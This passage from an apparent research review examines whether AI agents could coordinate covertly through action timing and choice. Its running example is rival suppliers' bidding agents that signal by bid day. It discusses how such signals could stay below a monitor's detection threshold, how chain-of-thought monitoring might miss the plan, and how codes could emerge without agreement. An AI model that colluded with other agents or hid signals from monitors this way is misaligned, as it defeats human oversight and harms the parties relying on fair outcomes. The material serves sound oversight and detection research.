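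The Poisson assumption is the easiest to drop. In *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2016) noted that real network traffic generally does not follow it, and proved similar results for other distributions of the gaps between packets, as long as the gaps are independent and everyone knows the distribution. In a stream of N packets, a sender can add about √N packets or convey a number of bits proportional to N. The secret code book and the clean timing are harder to do without. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) considered a sender and receiver who cannot use delays because they share no code book. They added that natural timing noise can make a delay code unreadable, for example where a network mixes several streams and then separates them.

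Agents' logs probably violate even the weaker assumptions. An agent may make five tool calls within a few seconds and then wait a minute while its model reasons, so the length of a gap depends on the gaps before it. Its pace also changes from task to task. This partly helps the monitor, because an agent that imitated the right mix of short and long gaps but put them in an unnatural order would stand out, and one that misjudged its own normal behaviour might be detected. But the monitor also has only an imprecise estimate of the agent's normal behaviour, so it has to tolerate larger deviations before raising an alarm. An action log that names the agent behind every request is closest to the second version of the model, in which the sender can only change the timing of actions it would have taken anyway.

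### Watermarks in the choice of actions

An agent's choice of what to do next can also carry information, and developers have a legitimate use for this. A behavioural watermark is a hidden pattern in an agent's actions that lets its owner show later which agent produced a log. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built one called AgentMark. At each step, the model lists the actions it might take next and gives each a probability. An ordinary agent program would pick one at random according to those probabilities. AgentMark uses a secret key and the next few bits of an identifier to pick one, so that each action keeps the probability the model gave it.

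Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent buying a ticket. After the agent has searched and booked, the model gives Search a probability of 0.40, Book 0.25, Pay 0.15, Check-in 0.12 and Modify 0.08. AgentMark splits these probabilities into groups of equally likely actions.

| Group | Probability of using the group | Probability of each action within it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.15 | 1 |
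| Search, Book | 0.20 | 1/2 |
| Search, Book, Pay | 0.09 | 1/3 |
| Search, Book, Pay, Check-in | 0.16 | 1/4 |
| All five | 0.40 | 1/5 |

Check-in belongs only to the last two groups, so its total probability is 0.16/4 + 0.40/5 = 0.12, as in the model's list. The other actions also keep their original probabilities.

A number derived from the key selects the group, which here contains all five actions. The next bits of the identifier are 01. AgentMark uses the key to scramble them into 10, binary for 2, and then to move one place further along the list. This gives position 3, counting from zero, which is Check-in. The model gave Check-in a 12% chance, although it is an odd action right after booking. A verifier with the key, the log and the model's list can reverse the steps and recover 01. Anyone without the key sees an agent that picks Check-in as often as the model's probabilities imply.

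That one action carried two bits. If the group is chosen at random, the step carries about 1.6 bits on average, and the most it could carry is 2.1, the entropy of the model's list. An agent that is nearly certain what to do next can convey fewer bits. In a simulated household called ALFWorld, AgentMark conveyed 1.19 bits per step, and the agents completed 89.3% of their tasks, compared with 89.5% without a watermark. A cruder watermark, which made a secret half of the actions more likely at each step, reduced the completion rate to 78.8%. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that require outside software, AgentMark conveyed 0.49 bits per step, or about 5 bits per task.

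The experiments show that ordinary choices can carry a message, but not that a language model could put one there unaided, because a separate program did the keyed selection and the model supplied only the probabilities. The guarantee also covers only the probabilities the model lists, which may differ from its actual behavior. The verifier needs almost the same information the agent had. When Huang and colleagues reworded the agent's observations at each step without changing their meaning, the share of steps decoded correctly fell from 100% to 17%. Rival agents, which do not see each other's tasks and instructions, would start with much less shared information.

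Sequential watermarking puts the pattern in the order of actions. An agent that does two things equally often can alternate between them or do each several times in a row, which changes the transitions between actions but not their frequencies. An, Park and colleagues (2026) used such transitions in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*. Their program, SeqWM, uses a key and the agent's last three actions to determine which next actions to favour, and makes those somewhat more likely. The favoured actions change with the preceding three, so the agent doesn't choose any fixed set of actions too often overall.

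To check a log, the verifier counts how often the agent took a favoured action and compares the count with the counts for 1,000 wrong keys. An and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks. The correct key gave a higher count than every wrong key in eight of the nine combinations, and a higher count than about 99% of them in the ninth. The method also tolerates gaps in the log, because removing one action affects only the few short sequences that contain it. In a scheme that numbers the steps, removing one action gives every later action the wrong number.

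SeqWM reveals only whether an agent has the watermark, while AgentMark conveys an identifier of many bits. SeqWM changes the probability of an action given the actions before it, so a monitor without the key could detect the change if it had a good enough model of the agent's normal transitions. AgentMark leaves those probabilities as the model listed them, so the same monitor would find no such change. A key would hide a signal between agents in the same way, but it would not hide the result, which is that B overprices the contracts A seeks.

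### Would the agent's reasoning give it away?

An agent would presumably have to plan a deliberate signal, and the plan might appear in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before it acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued more generally in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading this text gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed.

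This is a serious reply to the zero-information argument because it challenges the premise that an agent's text doesn't depend on whether it is signalling. If A reasons in writing that an early bid will keep B away, its text depends on the signalling. A monitor could also use that reasoning to tell whether an early bid was a signal, which it can't do from an action log, because an agent that bids early because its estimates are ready would have no need to mention B.

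But this works only if someone can read the agents' reasoning. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, about 83% of which showed only the agents' final actions and concealed their reasoning. The council would normally see only the two suppliers' bids, not the reasoning behind them. The reasoning may also contain no plan to find. An agent that learned by trial and error that early bids are profitable could bid early out of habit, without ever working out that B's reaction made them profitable.

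Even if a plan exists and the monitor can read the model's reasoning, the model may not write the plan down. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported the encouraging finding that leading models had little control over what their reasoning revealed. By November, OpenAI researchers expected models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated. If A's reasoning contains only an innocent explanation for a Monday bid, that is some evidence that A is not signalling, but weaker evidence than it would be from an older model.

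## Can AI agents control time and read it in others?

The best current agents can stop within 5% of a requested time on most tasks, and some can judge from a partner's silence what the partner probably holds. These agents rely on clocks outside the language model, and other recent models do much worse. Agent A would need the first skill to place a bid in a narrow time slot, and agent B would need the second to interpret the bid's timing. The experiments so far have tested both skills in agents that were not trying to hide their coordination.

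### A model without a clock

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in this process counts seconds. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two states. On standby, the model computes nothing, so an hour's pause leaves no more trace in it than a second's. While generating text, it could in principle estimate elapsed time by multiplying the number of tokens by the seconds each one takes. For example, 500 tokens at 0.02 seconds each take 10 seconds.

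The model has no information about its own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Nothing in the prompt shows which applies. The model has learned from training data how long people take over many tasks, and an operator can tell it the current time, but it has no access to how much time has passed since it began to write.

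Wang and colleagues tested whether models connect length with time. They showed six models pairs of chatbot answers of very different lengths, told them that the same system had written both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right between 67% and 92% of the time, and at least 93% when they also received the token counts. When timestamps showed that the longer answer had taken less time, the models differed. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, followed the timestamps in 99% of cases. The smaller Qwen-2.5-7B did so in 27% and otherwise chose the longer text.

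An agent depends on the software around its model, often called a harness, to tell the time and to pause. The harness can add a timestamp to each message and provide tools that return the current time or pause the agent. Ordinary tools also reveal timing information incidentally. For example, a file listing includes dates, and a software test reports how many seconds it took.

A clock reading is out of date by the time an agent acts on it. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a set of interactive tasks, has a wall-clock mode in which the environment keeps changing while the agent's model responds. An agent that observes something at time t acts at t + Δ, where Δ is the model's response time. For example, an agent that reads 11:59:50 and then reasons for 20 seconds acts at 12:00:10.

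Such delays can be long and irregular. *SentinelBench* (2026) measured how quickly agents reacted when an event they were monitoring for happened. Agents built on GPT-5.4 had a median reaction time of 42 seconds and a mean of 73 when they paused with a sleep tool, and a median of 52 seconds and a mean of 81 with another waiting tool. The means are much higher than the medians because some reactions were very slow.

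An agent whose actions are delayed by a random amount averaging 73 seconds could in theory convey about 26 bits an hour, based on Anantharam and Verdú's rate of 0.53 bits per mean delay. That rate assumes that delays are independent and exponentially distributed, which actual delays may not be.

### Judging elapsed time

Garikaparthi asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, ranging from a trivial program to a very hard one. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. For tasks they finished in seconds, both tended to give times that would suit a person. Two small open models were less biased, but their estimates had no significant relation to how long a task took.

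Estimates made after a task was finished were not much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and in longer jobs with tools it estimated 30 seconds for ten minutes of work. GPT-5 could not reliably tell which of two tasks would take longer. Garikaparthi included 11 pairs in which the task labeled harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 was right about two of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that GPT-5 was judging duration by apparent difficulty.

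In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) examined whether models use time information when they have it. In each of their test conversations, an assistant looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation, and the user asked a related question after a short, medium or long gap. Human judges decided whether the assistant should look the information up again or answer at once. On the paper's scale, a model that guessed would agree with the judges 50% of the time.

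Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. Most models looked things up more often once they had timestamps, even when the judges thought it unnecessary. They also looked things up more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they took the number of turns as a sign of how old the information was. Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models and found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

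Garikaparthi's models lacked the information they needed, while Cheng's had it but mostly failed to use it. The second failure matters more for the bidding agents because the council's portal displays every arrival time. Agent B could have A's entire bidding history in its context and still ignore the arrival times when choosing its prices.

Prompting and training can reduce that failure. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time had little effect, but detailed example rules helped advanced reasoning models such as o3. When Cheng and colleagues trained several small models on the judges' preferences, all improved greatly.

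### Working to a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents with access to clocks. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing test collections and include science questions, programming, computer use and automated research. The paper distinguishes three skills: working for a requested duration, forecasting how long a task will take, and estimating afterwards how long it took. The main tests covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

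To test the first skill, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added a sentence to each task asking the agent to work for a full period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one run to the next. A timer outside the agent's reach recorded when it stopped. The typical deviation is the geometric mean of the factors by which runs missed their targets, whether they stopped early or late. For a 20-minute request, a deviation of 1.18 means stopping after about 17 or 23.6 minutes, and 2.86 means stopping after about 7 or 57 minutes.

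| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested duration | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Typical deviation from the requested duration | 1.18 | 1.77 | 2.86 |
| Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Typical deviation of forecasts | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Typical deviation of estimates afterwards, without time cues | about 2.6 | 5.4 | about 2.6 |

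Fable mostly worked for as long as a task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to take. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It kept to the requested time much better on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. Its poor average may therefore reflect stopping when a task is finished more than an inability to keep time.

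But Fable also lost track of time in one run in Codex. Given 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then counted the 75 seconds from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. Agents can reason for long stretches between clock checks, so having a clock doesn't ensure that they keep time.

On 18 science and general-knowledge questions, Astra was typically about ten seconds late, regardless of how long it was asked to take. It took 1.4 minutes when asked for 1.25, 5.2 when asked for 5, and 20.2 when asked for 20. A delay this consistent would hardly affect a signal carried by the gaps between actions.

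The difference between the models persisted when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the models' harnesses. On the same 98 runs, Astra was on time in 61% with Codex and 27% with Claude Code, while Fable was on time in 1% with Codex and 5% with Claude Code. The swapped runs also went through a different online service, which may explain part of Astra's decline. An agent that learned to time its actions in one setting could lose some precision if its operator changed the harness or the provider.

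How much these timing errors matter to a signal depends on how far apart the options are. If an agent signalled by finishing after 5, 20 or 80 minutes, an observer would misread the signal only if the agent missed its target by more than a factor of two. Astra typically misses by far less than that, Sol by a little less and Fable by more.

The agents were not good at forecasting how long their work would take, even though Astra could stop close to a requested time. All three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but when no duration was requested, their median running times were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

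The third skill shows most clearly where an agent's knowledge of time comes from. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its own finished runs of 23 tasks had taken, and removed information in stages. With its session intact, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Removing its tools made little difference, because the transcript still contained timestamps and the durations of tool calls. When they also removed the timestamps, other time cues and the model's encrypted reasoning, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4. Astra's typical error grew 2.5-fold and Fable's 1.9-fold.

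Most of Sol's and Astra's errors without time cues came from short science questions. On the other tasks, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 1.7, Astra's by 1.4 and Fable's by 2.0, so agents can still make a rough guess from a long record of work. Agents can be accurate when their logs contain times, because they read them, but without those times they do little better than the older models that Garikaparthi tested.

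Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents learn to control their running time when their training emphasises instructions about duration, and they expect this control to improve. *Timely Machine* (2026) already trains for it directly by rewarding models for using all of a short time budget.

### A game in which silence is the only signal

Agent B needs a different skill, inferring from A's delay something that A knows and B does not. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) tests this with a simplified version of The Mind, a cooperative card game. Two players share a deck of cards numbered 1 to 100. Each receives one card in the first level, two in the second and so on up to ten, for a total of 110 cards across all levels. Together they must play each level's cards in ascending order, as quickly and with as few errors as possible.

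There are no turns, and the players may not communicate. Each sees the cards already played, the number of cards its partner still holds and the time since the last play. Playing a card while the partner holds a lower one is an error, and the game then plays the partner's lower cards automatically. The only clue to the partner's lowest card is how long the partner has waited.

A simple approach is the linear strategy. The player waits for a time proportional to the distance between the last card played, c, and its own lowest card, a:

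waiting time = τ × (a − c),

where τ is the tempo in seconds per card number. Suppose the last card was 10, one player's lowest card is 30 and the other's is 45. At 0.5 seconds per number, the first waits 0.5 × 20 = 10 seconds and the second would wait 0.5 × 35 = 17.5 seconds, so the cards come out in the right order. Two linear players with exactly the same tempo never make an error.

If the holder of 45 plays twice as fast, at 0.25 seconds per number, it plays after 8.75 seconds, which is too early. In this deal the cards come out in the wrong order only if the holder of 45 is more than 1.75 times as fast as its partner. With 30 and 31, the order is wrong if the holder of 31 is more than 5% faster.

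Players can correct such a mismatch by adjusting their tempo to the cards they see played. In Yang and colleagues' version, the new tempo is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the tempo just observed. After the early 45, the holder of 30 would shorten its tempo from 0.5 to 0.425 seconds. If the same deal came up again, it would play 30 after 8.5 seconds, just before the 45 at 8.75.

The Bayesian strategy treats silence as evidence. Suppose the holder of 30 knows that its partner has one card left. That card could be any of the other 89 numbers from 11 to 100, and 70 of these are higher than 30. The holder of 30 therefore starts out 79% confident that it has the lower card. As time passes, low cards in the partner's hand become less likely, because the partner would probably have played them. The strategy assumes that a partner whose lowest card is k stays silent for at least t seconds with probability

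e^(−(t / (τ(k − c)))²).

After 2.4 seconds at a tempo of 0.5, this probability is 0.3% for a partner who holds 12 and 94% for one who holds 29. Silence therefore nearly rules out the lowest cards but leaves those just below 30 almost as likely as before. Weighting all 89 possibilities by this probability raises the player's confidence to 85%, the threshold at which the Bayesian player in the experiment acts.

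The Bayesian player therefore plays 30 after about 2.4 seconds, while the linear player takes 10. If it held 45, it would start at 62% and wait about 11 seconds, compared with 17.5 for the linear player. The Bayesian player is faster because it accepts up to a 15% risk of error each time it plays. Its waiting time also depends on how many cards the partner has left, so an observer cannot work out the card from the delay alone.

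### How people and models played

Yang and colleagues used five computer-controlled partners. Two were linear and two were Bayesian, and one of each type calibrated its tempo while the other kept it fixed. The fifth decided at random each second whether to play. The researchers recruited 150 people, 30 for each partner. Three computer-use agents, running on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, also played 50 games each. These agents looked at screenshots and operated the same web page as the people.

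Ten models, including the same three, also played in text only. At each step of a simulated clock, the model received a prompt stating how long it had been waiting and chose whether to wait or play. The clock did not run while the model reasoned, so these playing times are not comparable with those of people or computer-use agents.

People and models generally achieved the best combination of speed and success with Bayesian partners. The computer-use agents matched people's success rates but took much longer to finish. Yang and colleagues doubt that slow reasoning alone explains this, since with some partners the agents hesitated no longer than people did. The agents may instead have waited longer to improve their accuracy. Some text-only models had higher success rates and shorter playing times than people had in even their most efficient games, but these models had the advantage that the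 clock stopped for them.

To find out how the players decided, Yang and colleagues calculated which of several strategies best predicted the timing in each game. A Bayesian strategy usually fitted the larger models best, and random play fitted the smaller ones. Exceptions included the Luna computer-use agent, which appeared to wait about equally long whatever its cards. People varied their approach with the partner. A constant wait fitted them best with the random partner and the linear partner that kept a fixed tempo, and Bayesian strategies did with the others. A good fit shows that a player's delays resembled those of a player calculating probabilities, but it does not prove that the player calculated them.

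Unlike most models, people also learned during the game. With the calibrating linear partner, people played 18.8% of their cards too early in the first third of the game and 12.6% in the last third. With the calibrating Bayesian partner, people's error rate fell from 14.6% to 10.7%. The partners' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the improvement came mainly from the people.

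GPT-6 Astra started with fewer errors than people, but its error rate changed less, going from 9.5% to 9.4% with the linear partner and from 10.0% to 7.2% with the Bayesian one. Across all the models, success and speed usually changed in opposite directions over a game. Only the Luna computer-use agent became both faster and more successful, and both gains could be due to chance.

Good initial guesses can make up for a lack of learning as long as the partner behaves roughly as expected. The five partners followed simple rules, and the game supplied the basic code that a longer wait means a higher card. A rival's agent might have a different tempo, or delay its bids for reasons unrelated to its interest in a contract. B would then have to learn A's habits from experience, as the people in the experiment did.

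One participant reported trying to slow the partner down "by pausing between cards". This is close to deliberate signalling, since the pause was meant to change what the partner did. Yang and colleagues did not test whether any model used its delays in this way.

The text-only models also had a weaker grasp of time than their results suggest. Yang and colleagues offered several of them a decision every second, every half-second or every quarter-second. A model that understood the elapsed time would have waited equally long in each case, but the waiting times often differed substantially, though larger models were more consistent. The models seemed to respond partly to how many times they had already chosen to wait. Some played at a similar pace even when the prompt counted earlier decisions and didn't mention seconds. Two copies of the same model could therefore interpret the same delay differently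 if their harnesses checked for new events at different intervals.

### How reliably an observer can decode order and timing

In The Mind, a player gradually reveals its card by not playing. A signal can also be a single action that an observer must match to one of several meanings. Liang and colleagues, who found that agents' web requests leak private information, measured how often this works. Their test page offered an agent four references, one of which matched what the agent was looking for, and tied each reference to a different signal. The agent showed which reference matched by the link it chose in one version, by the order of several requests in another, and by how long it waited in a third. The researchers then tried to identify the matching reference from the requests alone.

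Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The accuracy in the following table covers only attempts in which the agent produced a signal.

| Signal | Attempts that produced a signal | Correctly decoded | Bit error rate | Approximate bits per signal | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 98.7% | 93.8% | 3.6% | 1.55 | 6.4 |
| Order | 94.1% | 67.9% | 20.4% | 0.54 | 14.2 |
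| Timing | 87.3% | 58.6% | 26.1% | 0.34 | 26.5 |

The bits per signal follow from the bit error rates. Four equally likely options require two bits, so if each bit is wrong with probability p, a signal conveys about

2 × (1 − H(p)),

where H(p) is the uncertainty (entropy) about whether a bit is wrong. For timing, p is 0.261 and H(p) is 0.83, which leaves 0.17 bits for each of the two, or 0.34 in total. The formula assumes that errors in the two bits are independent and symmetric, meaning that a 0 turns into a 1 as often as the reverse.

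If errors were independent, as the first of these assumptions holds, both bits would be right (1 − p)² of the time, or 54.6% for timing and 63.4% for order. The measured accuracies are about four percentage points higher, so wrong bits tended to occur together, and each signal probably conveyed slightly more information than the table shows.

Order and timing work far better than chance but are poor substitutes for an open choice. To convey two bits reliably, a sender would need an average of at least four order signals or six timing signals, plus extras to replace any that never appeared. After accounting for missing signals and the time each attempt took, an open choice conveyed about 14 bits a minute, compared with 2.1 for order and 0.7 for timing.

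Encoding by order failed when an agent sent several requests at once or rearranged them to suit its own plan. Encoding by delay failed because response times varied. Both problems shrink when the options are further apart. A half-minute delay that makes one short pause look like another would not make a Monday bid look like a Friday bid. The 26% error rate therefore applies to fine timing on a web page and is weak evidence about agents that can choose between days.

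The agents in this test were following a page's instructions and had no reason to care whether anyone understood them. Agents with a shared goal might take more care to keep their requests in order or wait for the right moment. But Liang and colleagues fixed the meaning of every signal in advance, and rival suppliers' agents could not rely on having such an agreement.

### Keeping the signal hidden

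None of these experiments required secrecy. The people and computer-use agents who played The Mind had to confirm they understood that they could coordinate only through timing, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for each duration in plain words. Agents that can follow such a request might still be unable to send a timing signal without a monitor noticing.

To stay hidden, an agent has to keep its delays close to those of its cover behaviour, so it needs to know how long it normally takes. In *AgentTime*, even the best forecaster typically missed its own natural running time by a factor of 2.6, which suggests that an agent would often be wrong about this. A log of its earlier runs would help if the agent could read it.

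Secrecy also limits which delays an agent can use. Suppose an agent normally replies after one to two minutes and can control its timing to within ten seconds either way. Only three delays, of 70, 90 and 110 seconds, fit within the normal range without their margins of error overlapping, so each reply can carry at most 1.6 bits. An agent that didn't need to avoid notice could also use longer delays and convey more.

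Waiting can also leave evidence in the agent's own records, even if outsiders see only when it acts. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 49 runs in which Astra used tools and finished on time. In 14 of them, it apparently completed the task and then used a sleep command to wait until the time was up. The council would not see such a command on its portal, but supplier A's compliance team could find it in its own agent's tool calls.

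A sleep command is still weak evidence of signalling, because Astra slept only to fill the time it had been given. In another 24 of the 49 runs, it spent the end of the period re-checking earlier work, which may have been useful. If supplier A's agent had its bid ready on Monday and re-checked its costs until Friday, the compliance team would have to find out whether it was being careful or waiting for the right day to submit.

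## How do agents come to share a code?

Agents can come to share a code by training together, by interacting repeatedly, or by relying on expectations they already share. Experiments have produced codes in all three ways, but almost all of those codes carried information through which action an agent chose rather than when it acted.

A delay can carry a message only if the receiver can interpret it. Agent A could bid on Monday for the contracts its supplier wants and on Friday for the rest, or the other way round. Either code works equally well if agent B uses the same one. But A gains nothing by varying its bidding days unless B has a code for interpreting them, and B has no reason to watch the days until A varies them. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *How do communication systems emerge?*

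*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) describes a small game in which a pair of agents can get stuck without a code. The sender learns one of two equally likely messages and then chooses an action worth 4, 3 or 0 points. The receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess adds ζ points. If the sender always takes the 4-point action, the receiver learns nothing from it and guesses correctly half the time, so the pair average 4 + ζ/2. If the sender used the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, and the receiver understood this code, they would average 3.5 + ζ, which is better whenever ζ is more than 1. But neither agent can make the switch alone, because varying the actions loses points while the receiver ignores them, and the receiver learns nothing by paying attention while the sender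 always takes the same action.

### Training together

Joint training can overcome this obstacle because sender and receiver change together. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) used it to teach agents to bid in bridge, a card game in which two partners bid in turn to agree on how many rounds they will try to win. Each partner sees only their own 13 cards. A bid proposes a target and also reveals something about the bidder's hand. The study used a simplified version of the game in which the opponents always passed.

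Their method, Policy Belief Learning, gives each agent two parts. A belief module estimates the partner's cards from the bids so far, and a policy module chooses the next bid. Training alternates between the two. The reward for the policy is

r = r_e + α r_c,

where r_e is the game score and r_c measures how much closer to the truth a bid brings the partner's estimate, compared with its best estimate so far. The weight α sets how much being informative counts. During training, an agent can look up its partner's estimate and so find out which bids are informative.

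The agents developed a bridge bidding convention without human examples. When one bid a club, for instance, its partner raised its estimate of how many clubs the bidder held. A player that ignored its partner learned faster at first, but the agents overtook it after about 400 rounds of training. Agents that could recall only the latest bid did worse, and Tian and colleagues note that the order of bids carries important information in bridge. But that test removed both the earlier bids and their order, so it does not show the effect of order alone. The time an agent took to bid had no effect on the game.

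Agents can also respond to each other's movements. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) trained three simulated pursuers to catch an evader. Each pursuer learned separately and could see where the others were, but could not send messages. The pursuers first practised running straight at the evader with a 20% speed advantage, and then Grupen and colleagues slowed them down in stages. The trained pursuers could still catch the evader when moving at half its speed. The best alternative methods failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80% of the evader's.

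Grupen and colleagues calculated the mutual information between one pursuer's move and another's next move. It reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods. Some of this may not have been signalling, because even pursuers that ignored each other showed a small rise at low speeds, which they call "phantom coordination". A plausible common cause is the evader, which all the pursuers were chasing. In another version, the pursuers could not see each other but still coordinated by habit, each always approaching from its own side. That worked as long as they were at least as fast as the evader. Both versions tested the choice of direction at fixed time steps, not timing.

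### Messages inside a task

Sokota and colleagues made communication an explicit second goal in what they call a Markov coding game. The sender receives a message and then carries out an unrelated task, such as crossing a grid. The receiver sees the complete record of the sender's actions and guesses the message. The pair earn the task reward plus a bonus for a correct guess.

Their method begins by ignoring the message. The sender learns the task with a bonus for varied behaviour, by maximising the expected total of

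R + αH

over all steps, where R is the task reward, H is the entropy of its choice of action and α sets how much variety counts. The result is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. If two routes across the grid are equally good, for example, the policy uses both. Sender and receiver each get a copy.

The sender then couples messages to actions. At each step, it takes the probability of each message, given what the receiver has seen so far, and the probability of each action under the policy. It pairs them so that the action reveals as much as possible about the message without changing the overall probability of any action. For example, if two messages are equally likely and the policy goes left 70% of the time, the sender always goes left for the first message and goes left 40% of the time for the second.

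| | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Message 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

To send message 0, the sender always goes left. To send message 1, it goes left 40% of the time and right 60%. A move right proves that the message is 1. A move left raises the probability of message 0 to 71%, and both agents use this updated probability at the next step. If the policy again goes left 70% of the time, a second move left proves that the message is 0, while a move right makes message 1 about 95% likely.

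Since every action keeps its overall probability, the expected task reward is the same as under the varied policy, though that policy may earn less than the best possible one. This guarantee holds only on average over the messages. If message 1 came up four times out of five, the sender in the example would make its first move to the left only 52% of the time, and an observer who knew the policy could notice.

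On a four-by-four grid, the sender had eight moves to get from one corner to the opposite corner. Only 20 routes take the minimum of six moves, so a sender with 128 possible messages has to use some of the spare moves. The method conveyed nearly all the messages with little or no loss of reward. An agent that learned the task and the code together by ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed its message only slightly more than half the time, even with a perfect receiver.

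The method also worked with far larger messages. A sender conveyed a black-and-white image of 256 pixels while balancing a pole on a moving cart, and one of 484 pixels while playing the video game Pong. Without noise, the receiver recovered both images perfectly and the sender still got the highest possible score. Sokota and colleagues then added noise by replacing 5% of the sender's actions with random ones. In the pole task, the score stayed high but some pixels were wrong. In Pong, the image stayed intact, but the sender won only about 80% of its games. The sender encoded all the information in which actions it chose at fixed steps, so these experiments did not test timing either.

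Later work simplified the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, argued that inferring a partner's intentions becomes unreliable in complex tasks. They gave all agents the same map from messages to certain actions, such as hints in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own. The message again lay in which hint a player chose, and one hint could tell three teammates different things. The sender adds up the teammates' numbers and sends the remainder after division by, say, eight. The numbers 3, 6 and 7 add up to 16, which leaves 0. A teammate that can work out the 3 and the 6 from the cards it sees then knows that its own number is 7. With this scheme, the agents' best run averaged 24.91 points out of 25, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning method.

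In each of these studies, somebody trained the agents in a common environment or gave them a common policy or map. Rival suppliers would not normally arrange that, though they might buy agents from the same vendor. If the vendor had trained those agents to maximise a shared profit, its training records would be better evidence than anything in the council's log.

### Dealing with each other repeatedly

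Agents from different developers would have to build a code as they went along. A signal can develop from behaviour that already reveals something, when others learn to respond to that behaviour and it changes because of their response. Biologists call this ritualisation. According to Scott-Phillips and colleagues, it appears to be more common in nature than the other known route, sensory manipulation, in which a signaller exploits a response that the receiver already has. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) built a computer model that started with no communication. Communication arose in the model by two main routes, which matched those that biologists had observed.

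Ritualisation would solve the bidding agents' chicken-and-egg problem. A first bids early on northern roads because they are near its supplier's depot, so its timing starts as a side channel. B learns to leave those contracts alone, which makes them more profitable for A. A then has a reason to bid early on other contracts it wants, even far from the depot. The side channel gradually becomes a covert channel, without either agent having to propose a code.

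*Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* (Spike, Stadler and colleagues, 2016) compared several models of how learners arrive at a convention and found three common requirements: information about what a signal refers to, a bias against ambiguity, and some loss of information, for example through forgetting. A council that publishes the winning prices helps meet the first requirement, because B can then check which contracts A really wanted.

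Experiments with language models show that regular signals do not guarantee better coordination. Buscemi and colleagues had GPT-4o agents exchange sequences of ten numbers, and also had pairs of agents play the same game for ten rounds. The games were Snowdrift, Harmony, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Whatever the other player does, a player does best to cooperate in Harmony and not to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, a player does best to match the other's choice. The researchers instructed each agent to be either cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew which the other was. They also tried Claude and Mistral models, but left them out because the models' strategies were unstable.

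In Harmony, the agents' decimal numbers became more uniform when the game was repeated. The number 5 made up 65% of them in one-round games and 83% in ten-round games, and entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.21, out of a maximum of 1. But entropy hardly changed in Stag Hunt, and it rose from 0.54 to 0.62 in Snowdrift and from 0.39 to 0.43 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents also tended to reuse numbers from the game's payoff table, so some of the regularity may reflect the table rather than an invented code.

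Cooperation did not improve, and pairs with at least one selfish agent generally cooperated less in the last of ten rounds than in a one-round game. Buscemi and colleagues also measured how closely the change in cooperation over the ten rounds matched the change when agents could write to each other in English. The correlation was 0.49 for pairs that exchanged decimal numbers and 0.44 for pairs that exchanged nothing, so the numbers may have contributed very little. The study tested the content of messages, not their timing, and its entropy measure ignored the order of the numbers because it pooled them all.

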